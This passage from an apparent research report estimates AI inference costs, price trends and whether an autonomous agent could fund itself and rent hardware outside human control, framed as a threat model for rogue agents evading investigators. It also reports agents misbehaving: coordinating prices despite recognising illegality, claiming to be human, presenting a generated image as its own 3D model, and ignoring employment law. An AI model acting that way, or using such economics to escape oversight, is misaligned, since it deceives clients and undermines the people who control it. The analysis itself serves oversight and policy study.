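Knoop and Holtmann made a similar calculation for gaming cards in January 2026. Electricity for an RTX 5090 running an 8-billion-parameter model and handling many requests at once cost 0.1 to 0.5 cents per million tokens, at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour. Long prompts raised this to as much as 14 cents. They estimate that the hardware, with its price spread over two years, adds 1 to 5 cents per million tokens if the card stays busy.

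Both studies use an assumed price of $2,000 for the card. The table shows their results at that price and what the same formulas give at $6,500 if API prices haven't changed.

| Hardware and use | Compared with | Card at $2,000 | Card at $6,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 127 million tokens a month | GPT-5 | 2.3 months | 7.4 months |
| Same formula, 10 million tokens a month | GPT-5 | 29 months | 93 months |
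| Knoop and Holtmann, 30 million tokens a day | GPT-5 nano | 292 days | 950 days |
| Knoop and Holtmann, 30 million tokens a day | GPT-5 mini | 59 days | 192 days |
| Knoop and Holtmann, 30 million tokens a day | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 14 days |

The four-day result compares a small model with one of the most capable models of its time, so it applies only to work that both can do. Knoop and Holtmann consider GPT-5 nano and mini the fairer comparison. Thirty million tokens a day is also a lot for one card. It averages 347 tokens a second around the clock, which the RTX 5090 can reach only by serving many requests at once. Knoop and Holtmann calculate that at one million tokens a day, the card would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to pay for itself against GPT-5 nano.

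Neither calculation includes the rest of the computer, repairs or maintenance time. Pan and colleagues name staffing and maintenance as costs to add in future work. Both studies also compare an open model at home with a closed model online, but the buyer could get the same open model from a hosting company that runs it on busy servers. Owning the hardware would probably take longer to pay off compared with that option. Neither study counts what the owner could get by selling the hardware, which would shorten the payback time. Someone who bought an RTX 5090 for $2,000 could have sold it at a profit in late 2026.

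For a single agent, owning a card saves money slowly. At 50 tokens a second, a 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 would write 4.3 million tokens a day and use up to $1.66 of electricity. The same output from GPT-5 mini would cost $8.64 at January's price. The card would pay for itself in about two and a half years if the agent never stopped writing. Counting API charges for input tokens would shorten that time, and idle hours would lengthen it. A better reason than savings for an agent or its operator to own the card is that no seller could close the account.

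## Whether the price of AI work is falling

Hardware became more expensive in 2026, but researchers who track the price of AI work report that this price is falling, at rates from 40 per cent to several hundredfold a year. Some of that range reflects uncertainty, but most of it is because the researchers measure different things.

### Three prices that are easy to confuse

The *token price* is what a seller charges for a million tokens. The *score price* is the lowest cost at which any model on sale reaches a fixed score, such as 75 per cent on a science exam. The *frontier task price* is the cost of having one of the best current models complete the hardest work it can do.

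The token price is a poor guide to the other two, because

cost of a completed task = tokens per attempt × average price per token ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

(This assumes the user can recognise a failed attempt and try again.)

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down what coding agents spend at Kimi K3's list prices. With the model set to think briefly, the text the agents wrote made up 3.6 per cent of the tokens but 54 per cent of the bill. Cached text, which the model had already read, made up 90 per cent of the tokens and 27 per cent of the bill. Those shares imply that writing a token costs about 50 times as much as rereading a cached one. At the highest thinking setting, the agents reread so much cached text that the average token cost about a quarter less, but an agent that uses more tokens can still cost more overall.

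The cost per bug fixed also depends on the success rate. On one task, agents given only the raw bug report fixed the bug 47 per cent of the time at the lowest effort setting and 99 per cent at higher ones. A high-effort attempt could therefore cost twice as much and still be slightly cheaper per bug fixed.

### The price of a token

The median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 three years later, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Buyers save mainly by switching to newer models, because the price of any one model seldom changes. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) recovered 21,024 list prices, most of them from archived web pages, and found that models already on sale became only about 7 per cent cheaper a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

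Epoch AI measured how much users save by switching to newer models, using prices from about 2023 to early 2025. For each of six benchmarks, it took an older model's score, listed the later models that scored at least as high for less money, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their token prices. GPT-4, for example, scored 33 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's small open-weight model Phi 4 scored 53 per cent at $0.12. The fitted price for GPT-4's score fell about 40-fold a year.

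The price fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The median across all 21 combinations of benchmark and score, based on fitted prices, was about 46-fold a year. The 900-fold figure comes from only four models, released between May and December 2024. The price fell 62-fold in those seven months, and the 900-fold rate is what that pace would produce over a full year.

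This study does not account for how many tokens a model needs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that this makes the study weak evidence about reasoning models, which write far more per answer, and that its results are probably unusually sensitive to models tuned for benchmarks.

### The price of a fixed score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues instead calculated the cost of whole test runs. They took each model's lowest input and output prices from archived pages of the comparison site Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens used on three benchmarks, which Epoch AI had recorded for many of the same models. The largest dataset, for GPQA-Diamond, had 138 prices for 93 models.

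They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted

log(cost of the test) = a + b × score + c × time

where c gives the change in cost over time at an unchanged score. (They rescaled the scores so that a point near 100 per cent counts for more than a point near 50.)

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% interval | Open-weight models only |
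|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | Too little data |

The software result is based on only 13 prices, and its uncertainty interval includes a price increase. The savings also reach only people who keep switching to the best-value model. Across all open-weight models, including poor-value ones, the cost of achieving a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of 1.2 a year, which was indistinguishable from no change.

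To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues reasoned that any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. A fall in open-weight prices therefore probably has a technical cause. They then removed the fall in hardware prices, which an earlier estimate put at 30 per cent a year, from the open-weight figures. They attribute the remaining fall, about 3.2-fold in science and 3.3-fold in mathematics, to better models and software, and the faster fall in closed-model prices to shrinking profit margins.

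*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a newer Epoch AI report by Emberson and Roodman, also counts tokens and finds a slightly faster decline. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, it tracked the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks since 2023 and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. By comparison, the price of DNA sequencing, a standard example of a collapsing price, fell 1.84-fold a year between 2001 and 2025.

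Emberson and Roodman's average combines a fast early fall with a slower later one. Costs fell 66 per cent a quarter just after a model first reached a given score, but 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would cut costs about 75-fold and less than fivefold, respectively. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* relays one explanation that they consider plausible: the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until others catch up, so part of the early fall is lost profit rather than cheaper computing.

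### A slower fall across the whole market

Zhu's main estimate is much lower. It compares models of equal capability across the whole market, where the other studies follow the cheapest option. Zhu estimated each model's capability from up to 64 benchmarks and fitted

log(price per token) = a + b × capability + month effect

Prices for models of the same capability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59. This estimate comes from the month effect, which fell by 0.51 a year (1 − e^(−0.51) ≈ 0.40). Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared. Prices did not fall from January to July 2026.

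The lowest token price among models above a fixed capability level fell by 37 to 57 per cent a year, depending on the level, which is only slightly closer to the other studies' estimates. Both of Zhu's estimates also cover only the period from January 2025, after some of the steepest falls, and token prices don't reflect the savings from models that need fewer tokens.

Zhu tried to correct for that by estimating the price of a completed task, but the answer changed direction with the method.

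| Method | Months covered | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 to July 2026 | Up 36% | Down 46% to up 326% |
| Rolling 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | Up 120% | Down 15% to up 475% |
| Rolling 13-month windows | March 2026 to July 2026 | Down 38% | Down 77% to up 86% |

A rolling window gives no result until it is full, so a series with a longer window starts later. The 13-month version covers only four monthly changes, and a few new models could easily change whether it shows a rise or a fall. A more serious problem is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month.

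Zhu reported a per-task result in the first version of the paper, in August 2026, but withdrew it in the November revision. Zhu now claims only that token prices at constant capability fell several times as fast as the prices of models already on sale, and that the data don't establish a fall in the price per task. The data don't rule out such a fall either, since they include just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data.

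Any forecast depends heavily on the choice of measure. Suppose a piece of work costs a hundred times what a person can afford.

| Measure | Yearly fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token price at a fixed score (median) | 46-fold | 1.2 years |
| Emberson and Roodman, cost per question | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| *The Price of Progress*, mathematics | 11.7-fold | 1.9 years |
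| *The Price of Progress*, science | 5.3-fold | 2.8 years |
| Zhu, token price at constant capability | 1.7-fold | 9 years |

The three middle rows fit this case best because they count tokens and follow the cheapest model, but they apply more to exam questions than to long agent work. The estimate of two to three years may be optimistic if the fall in prices slows as Emberson and Roodman found.

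### Whether the cost of thinking longer persists

Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best models on their benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models grew and reasoned for longer. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its high setting on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles. When the cost of the test was held constant, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast.

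Ord expects this burden to last. As Epoch AI summarises his argument, he thinks *reinforcement learning* helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. The longer outputs cost money every time the model is used, unlike training. Ord adds that this would make the first AI systems to match human workers more expensive to run.

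He also estimates that improving a model through reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing. In a chart that OpenAI published with o1, a hundredfold increase in reasoning per question raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Because the second gain was about half the first, matching the first through reinforcement learning would take two such increases, or 10,000 times the computing. If that is right, developers will soon find it cheaper to let models reason longer than to train them more, and the cost per use will keep growing.

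Epoch AI accepts that new abilities are expensive at first but argues that their price then falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens of output to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost nearly three times as much each, but the total bill was about a third of o4-mini's. At that rate, the price of reaching the score fell about fivefold a year.

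Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axes, and training methods have improved since. In one smaller-scale study, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same increase in computing.

Ord is mostly right that costs at the frontier have kept rising, and Epoch AI is mostly right that the cost of matching last year's frontier has kept falling. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* supports Ord on frontier costs, finding that the number of tokens a model can use productively grows over time. Epoch AI has the better evidence on the cost of any fixed ability, though it cautions that very small models may never make good general agents, however well developers train them, and that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their scores suggest.

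Routine work such as renting a server should get cheaper for a rogue agent, but staying hidden from investigators who use the newest models would require it to pay frontier prices.

Even a high price for AI work may be low compared with a person's pay. Redwood Research tested limits on AI spending that ranged from a quarter to a thirty-second of what a human would cost. Models failed more often on longer tasks, but when they succeeded, they were more likely to have stayed within the limit on long tasks than on short ones.

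### How tokens get cheaper while rents rise

Tokens get cheaper when a GPU's output grows faster than its rent. For example, they would get cheaper if rent rose by half in a year while output per GPU-hour grew two and a half times.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per GPU-hour | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| Tokens per GPU-hour | 8 million | 20 million |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.50 | $0.30 |
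| Cost of a fixed task (2 million tokens, then 1 million) | $1.00 | $0.30 |
| Cost of the hardest task models can do (2 million tokens, then 10 million) | $1.00 | $3.00 |

On the same hardware, the price of a token falls by 40 per cent, the price of a fixed task falls by 70 per cent because a better model needs fewer tokens, and the price of a frontier task triples.

Output has been growing faster than the amount of hardware. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore did about 1.8 times as much agent work. That would more than offset the 35 per cent rise in H100 rents between January and October 2026, but not the 120 per cent rise that Ornn's index shows for the B200. A host paying the new B200 rents would have to more than double its output per chip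 to keep its cost per token from rising.

Sellers can also hold prices down temporarily by accepting lower profits. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) claims that some companies with spare capacity have sold tokens below cost, and warns that this may not last. Spare capacity became scarcer during 2026, so these discounts may already be shrinking.

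### How much of the fall reaches a private copy

Someone running a private copy benefits when developers release a better open-weight model. A smaller model with the same ability needs less hardware, and one that reasons more concisely needs fewer tokens. Some software improvements help too. Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle with one user, and it tripled Kimi K3's speed in vLLM's test. But methods for packing many customers' caches into memory do little for one user. *The Price of Progress* also notes that the overheads of mixture-of-experts models make them less efficient at small scale.

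Lower profit margins and below-cost offers don't reduce the cost of running a private copy, because its owner never paid a seller's margin. The steep early price drops in Emberson and Roodman's data therefore probably overstate how fast that cost falls.

The best available estimate is that the cost of running a private copy falls 3.2-fold a year, which is the rate for open-weight models after removing changes in hardware prices. The 90 per cent interval is 1.5 to 6.8, and the estimate may be a little high because it is based on the prices of hosts with many customers. Someone who already owned a suitable graphics card would get the whole benefit. A new buyer would get much less, because the price of an RTX 5090 rose about 2.2-fold in the year to September 2026. Dividing 3.2 by 2.2 shows that the hardware cost of the same work would have fallen by only about 30 per cent, and at the low end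 of the interval it would have risen.

Running a private copy also loses the savings from batching, but this affects the level of costs more than the trend. At Nebius's October prices, Kimi K3 costs about $190 per million tokens for one user on eight B300s and $30 for 24 users sharing sixteen. If that sixfold gap stays constant and costs fall 3.2-fold a year, a lone user reaches a given cost about 19 months after the shared server does. The delay would grow if hosts found further savings that require many customers. An operator with enough work for two dozen agents at once could avoid most of the delay.

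## Whether an agent could earn more than it costs to run

Somebody has to pay for the hardware an agent runs on. If that is a person or a company, the agent stops when they stop paying. An agent with its own income could outlast its sponsor, but it would have to meet this condition:

income per hour of paid work × share of hours with paid work > hourly cost of hardware + power + tools + failed work

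*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states nearly the same condition. Over a day or a week, an agent's expected income has to cover what it spends on the model, paid tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and retries after failures.

Income varies, so an agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money in a bad month. The savings it needs depend on its hardware. A month without work would cost about $54,700 on the rented server that can hold Kimi K3, but about $63 in electricity on a gaming card that someone has already paid for.

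Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents soon but concede there is little evidence yet of agents supporting themselves for long. They also note that hardly any benchmark measures both income and running costs, so most of the comparisons below combine figures from different sources.

### What an agent costs per hour

Estimates of an agent's hourly cost range from 40 cents to several hundred dollars. Some are for an hour of running time, and others are for the amount of work a skilled person would do in an hour. The second kind is easier to compare with wages.

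Ord made an estimate of the second kind in December 2025. Using a METR chart of models' 50 per cent time horizons at different levels of spending, he divided the spending by the time horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. At the task length where each model's hourly cost was lowest, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 40 cents an hour and o3 cost about $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

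Costs rise steeply as tasks approach the limit of what a model can do. Grok 4's cost rose from 40 cents to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 on 90-minute tasks. Since the models fail half of the tasks at these lengths, an agent paid only for successes would spend about twice as much per hour of paid work. Ord suspects the figures for OpenAI's models are several times too high, because METR seems to have estimated their prices. All the models are more than a year old, so the same tasks should be cheaper now.

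Retrying is an expensive way to complete longer jobs. If a model has an even chance of finishing a one-hour task and is equally likely to fail in every hour, it will finish a four-hour task one time in 16. It would need 16 attempts on average to succeed once, and someone would have to identify the one that worked.

Newer hourly cost figures also vary widely. In September 2026, Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* reported that GPT-6 Astra took 7.9 hours and cost $375.70 to attempt 30 programming tasks, or about $48 an hour. It solved 28 per cent of them, at a cost of $12.50 per attempt and $45 per solved task. Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a much cheaper model.

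### What agents would earn as freelancers

The most detailed evidence on pay comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 240 completed freelance projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, videos, sound effects, games and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three reviewers compare its result with the professional's. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its version.

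The professionals received an average of $632.60 per project and took an average of 28.9 hours, which is about $22 an hour. The median project paid $200. The freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had earned an average of $23,364 for 2,341 hours of work on Upwork, or about $10 an hour. An agent doing this kind of work would compete with people at those rates, not with the $120-an-hour engineer in Ord's comparison.

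When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. People had been paid $1,720 for those projects, out of $143,991 for the whole set. Reviewers found poor quality in 46 per cent of the agents' results, missing parts in 36 per cent, and corrupted or empty files in 18 per cent.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. By October, Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 per cent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83.

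Some of the improvement came from a more generous set-up. At launch, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* limited spending on computing to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety later raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. It also gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its work.

These limits allow a rough comparison of income and cost. The first income column multiplies each success rate by the average price. This probably overstates income, because the projects Manus completed were worth only about half as much as the average project. The second income column assumes that the projects other agents completed were also worth about half the average.

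| Agent | Projects accepted | Income per attempt at the average price | Income per attempt if easier projects pay less | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $16 | $8 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $19 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $25 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $48 | $150 |

The agents usually spent less than the limit, so some of them may have been close to covering their computing costs. But nobody actually paid them. Each agent is credited with what a client once paid a human, and it gets the projects for free. A real freelancer has to find clients, agree on what they want, make changes and wait for payment. Mazeika and colleagues left out all work that requires talking to the client. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes a similar point about this benchmark and two others, arguing that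 the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean an agent could do the whole job.

Even the best agent fails on nearly four projects out of five, and a freelancer with that record would struggle to find clients. An agent could protect its reputation by submitting only its good work, but it would need a way to identify that work. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built to replace its human reviewers accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's results, while the humans accepted 6.25 per cent. The human reviewers therefore rejected at least 65 per cent of the work that the judge approved. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator as if it were a view of its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen.

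Agents do better at programming. The SWE-Lancer benchmark (2025) tested whether models could earn $1 million from real freelance software jobs. On a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2, Scale Labs lists a top score of 99.4 per cent. An agent looking for income would probably start with programming, but so would every company with access to the same models.

### Simulated businesses

Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can run a business for a long time without losing track of it. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent operates a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail, and customers ask for refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the test, calculates that a good strategy would make about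 $63,000.

Andon Labs also runs a version in which several models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight Kimi K3. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, or about $31 per simulated day. The contest's conditions differ from the single-player test's, but a balance of that size doesn't suggest that current models are close to the best possible result.

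The models earned some of this money in ways that could get a real business into trouble. They began to coordinate their prices, although GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum it had proposed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could be illegal and later moved towards it anyway. Over six runs, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. The difference is only about $108 a run, so unpaid refunds explain little of Opus 5's balance. In a real business, though, customers refused a refund could complain to the payment company or stop buying.

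Success in the simulation also doesn't reliably predict success at other work. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, reports that Fable 5 earned less than the older Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort. Yet Fable 5 did about twice as well as Opus 4.8 on the freelance projects.

### Trials with real money

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses, and none of the published results shows a lasting profit. The first, Project Vend, was a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office run by an agent called Claudius. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the machine lost money at first. Anthropic's employees talked Claudius into steep discounts, and at one point it claimed to be human. A similar trial in a newsroom lost more than $1,000, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by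 AI*, and Anthropic concluded that its agents still needed substantial human support.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their total sales at over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine, and labels the figure "not profits".

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, a budget of $100,000 and a lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and manages the human staff. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that after five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 and the budget had shrunk to just over $60,000. Andon Labs owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the AI alone.

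Luna's AI therefore cost about $130 a day, or $5.50 an hour, and the shop's revenue was about the same. With free premises, free stock and no wages, the shop would only have broken even. Luna estimated that it needed about $500 a day in revenue, according to Bloomberg, as relayed by bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Some of Luna's decisions probably hurt sales, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

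Luna's results also depend on human work. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and handles personnel matters. According to etailment, the company had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm that has similar problems. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. If Mona cost as much to run as Luna, ten customers would have to spend $13 each to cover the tokens.

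These trials are a harsh test of whether an agent could support itself. Shops have rent and staff, which an online agent wouldn't need, and Andon Labs set up its shop to learn what agents can do rather than to make money. But even with rent and staff left out, revenue compares unfavourably with AI costs. The trials also used closed models at retail prices, so a cheaper model would have reduced the bill, though it might have made worse decisions.

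The most encouraging example is an online agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post, according to a report cited by Qu and colleagues. That would cover a week's electricity for a gaming card ($14.50) about 14 times, but not a week of Luna's AI costs (about $920). The $200 is revenue from only one week, and a person set the agent up. At 1,000 tokens a post, one gaming card could generate all 2,000 posts in about half a day, so many other people could do the same.

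### Three ways to run the agent

This section combines the costs and benchmark results to estimate which kinds of agent might break even. The estimates use NVIDIA's typical agent step, in which the agent reads 6,400 new tokens and writes 400 in about 13 seconds. An agent running nonstop takes about 277 steps an hour. The estimates also assume that a freelance project takes 1,000 steps, which is close to the number that the benchmark's $50 limit would buy at the hosted price used below.

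An RTX 5090 gaming card running a 27-billion-parameter model draws up to 575 watts, which costs about 9 cents an hour at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Spreading a $6,500 purchase price over two years adds 37 cents, for a total of 46 cents an hour. At about 50 tokens a second, the card would generate 400 tokens in 8 seconds. That leaves 5 seconds to process the new text, so the card could roughly keep up with NVIDIA's pace.

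Running Kimi K3 on a rented server with eight B300 GPUs costs $76 an hour at the October list price. One agent with the server to itself would have to earn $1,824 a day to cover the rent, which is the pay for nearly three average freelance projects. A hundred agents sharing the server would cost 76 cents an hour each, but they would be much slower. NVIDIA's set-up served 24 users on 16 GPUs, so eight GPUs should serve about 12 at the same speed. With a hundred agents, each would take one step every 108 seconds.

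The server might not have enough memory for all hundred agents at once. After loading the model, each chip has about 83 GB free, and the cache for an agent's 64,000-token text takes nearly 1 GB per chip. About 85 of these caches would fit, or fewer after software overhead. The agents would have to keep their texts shorter, or some would have to wait while the server stored their caches elsewhere.

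An agent that buys Kimi K3 as hosted tokens pays nothing while it is idle. At the prices Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.5 in January, a step would cost 4.2 cents before the charge for cached text. If cached text makes up 27 per cent of the bill, as it did for coding agents at Kimi K3's list prices, the total is about 5.8 cents a step, or $16 an hour of continuous work. Companies that host an open-weight model can compete with each other, so they would probably charge less.

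These open-weight models have no scores on the freelance benchmark, so their income has to be guessed from similar closed models. Small models of the Qwen3.6 generation score about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index. When the benchmark came out, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned a notional $210 from the 240 projects, or 88 cents per attempt, and Manus earned $7.17 per attempt. Kimi K3 is level with frontier models from February and March 2026. Opus 4.6, from February, had 4.2 per cent of its projects accepted, and the newer GPT-5.5 had 6.3 per cent. If 5 per cent of Kimi K3's projects were accepted, it would earn between $15 and $32 per attempt.

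| Case | Cost per agent-hour | Cost per attempt, always busy | Cost per attempt, busy a quarter of the time | Guessed income per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B model, card already paid for | $0.09 | $0.31 | $1.25 | $0.88 to $7.17 |
| 27B model, card bought for $6,500 | $0.46 | $1.65 | $6.60 | $0.88 to $7.17 |
| Kimi K3, one agent on the server | $76 | $274 | $1,100 | $15 to $32 |
| Kimi K3, 100 agents on the server | $0.76 | $23 | $92 | $15 to $32 |
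| Kimi K3 as hosted tokens | $16 while working | $58 | $58 | $15 to $32 |

Of these, only the small model on a card that is already paid for has a good chance of covering its costs. A single Kimi K3 agent on its own server would lose money on almost any work available to it. A hundred agents might break even if they always had work. The hosted agent would lose money at Opus 4.5's prices but could break even if they fell by about half.

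Finding clients would be harder for all of them than the table implies. Clients would accept only 0.8 to 2.5 per cent of the small model's work, so it would need 40 to 120 clients for each one that paid. A hundred Kimi K3 agents would finish about 80 projects a day, and clients would reject 76 of them. Few freelance platforms would tolerate that many rejections for long. The estimates also leave out paid tools and platform fees. A small model might do worse than the closed models used here because it loses track of long tasks more easily.

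The small model also doesn't need to earn anything to keep running. Electricity for the card costs about $760 a year, which plenty of people could pay out of interest or for some purpose of their own. Earnings matter much more for an agent that needs a large model, because few people would spend $670,000 a year to keep one running.

The best score on the freelance benchmark rose from 2.5 to 21 per cent in a year. If an open-weight model that cost about as much to run as Kimi K3 reached 21 per cent in 2027, each attempt would bring in between $64 and $134 at current prices. A hundred agents on one server would then need paid work for less than half of their hours to cover their costs. This assumes that clients keep paying what they paid human freelancers.

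### Why competition would lower the pay

If an agent running an open-weight model can do a job at a profit, a company can usually do the same job with the same model. Companies would undercut each other until the price was close to what it cost them to do the work.

An agent outside human control would often have higher costs than these companies. Running Kimi K3 for 1,000 steps costs about $23 on a busy server, but an agent with a server to itself would spend $274. If competition brought the price of such a job down to $40, the company would make $17 and the agent would lose $234. The company could also sign a long contract for cheaper hardware, advertise openly, show clients a record of good work, and use a stronger closed model if that was worth the extra cost. The client could also buy the tokens directly, without hiring either.

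Competition would affect the small model too, though it might leave a little profit. A card generating 50 tokens a second produces text in an hour that would have cost 36 cents from GPT-5 mini in January. If clients paid no more than that for similar work, an agent on a card that was already paid for would make 27 cents an hour after electricity. On a new card, it would lose 10 cents an hour. Even at a profit of 27 cents an hour each, it would take about 280 cards running nonstop to pay for one Kimi K3 server.

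The argument is weaker for work that models have only just learned to do. At its $150 limit, Fable 5 would cost up to $949 per accepted freelance project, more than the average human charged. As long as that is true, the price will depend mostly on human pay, and an agent that was unusually good at choosing projects could earn well above its costs. This opportunity might not last, because Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of reaching a new score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. Qu and colleagues also expect profitable opportunities to fade.

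Competition also pushes prices only as low as companies' full costs, which include staff, taxes and a return for investors, so an agent with no staff or investors could charge less. If somebody else had bought its card, it might undercut a company on simple jobs even though its tokens cost more to produce. For work that needs Kimi K3, the saving would rarely be enough, because the agent would have to make up the difference between $274 and $23 or find enough work to keep dozens of agents busy.

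Agents currently seem able to earn only small amounts reliably. They can produce blog posts in bulk, but each one brings in about 10 cents, and they still fail most of the projects that pay hundreds of dollars. An agent would earn the most after models learn to do better-paid work but before companies drive down the price of that work. This competition wouldn't reduce what an agent could earn from crime in the same way, because lawful companies don't offer those services.

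## How much hardware could be gathered, and which controls reach it

How much hardware an agent can rent depends on its income, how much hardware exists, and who owns it. One copy of a model uses so little of the supply that ownership barely matters. Thousands of copies of a large model would use enough for owners to notice, so it matters how much hardware the biggest companies don't own.

### Who owns AI hardware

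Researchers compare AI chips in *H100-equivalents*, dividing each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's. One of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200, is worth about 2.5. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own 71 per cent of the world's AI chips, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about a quarter of the world's total and Chinese companies just over 5 per cent. Its *Methodology* adds estimates for CoreWeave, the largest specialist cloud, and for Elon Musk's company xAI. Subtracting all these shares leaves about 17 per cent for everyone else.

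| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | About 14.2 million | 71% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | About 1 million | Just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Everyone else | About 3.4 million | 17% |

Nobody seems to have a full breakdown of the last row. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists dozens of smaller specialist clouds, government-backed projects outside the United States, companies that buy their own servers, and research laboratories. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialist clouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 hold at most a quarter of the last row, and the rest is divided into even smaller holdings.

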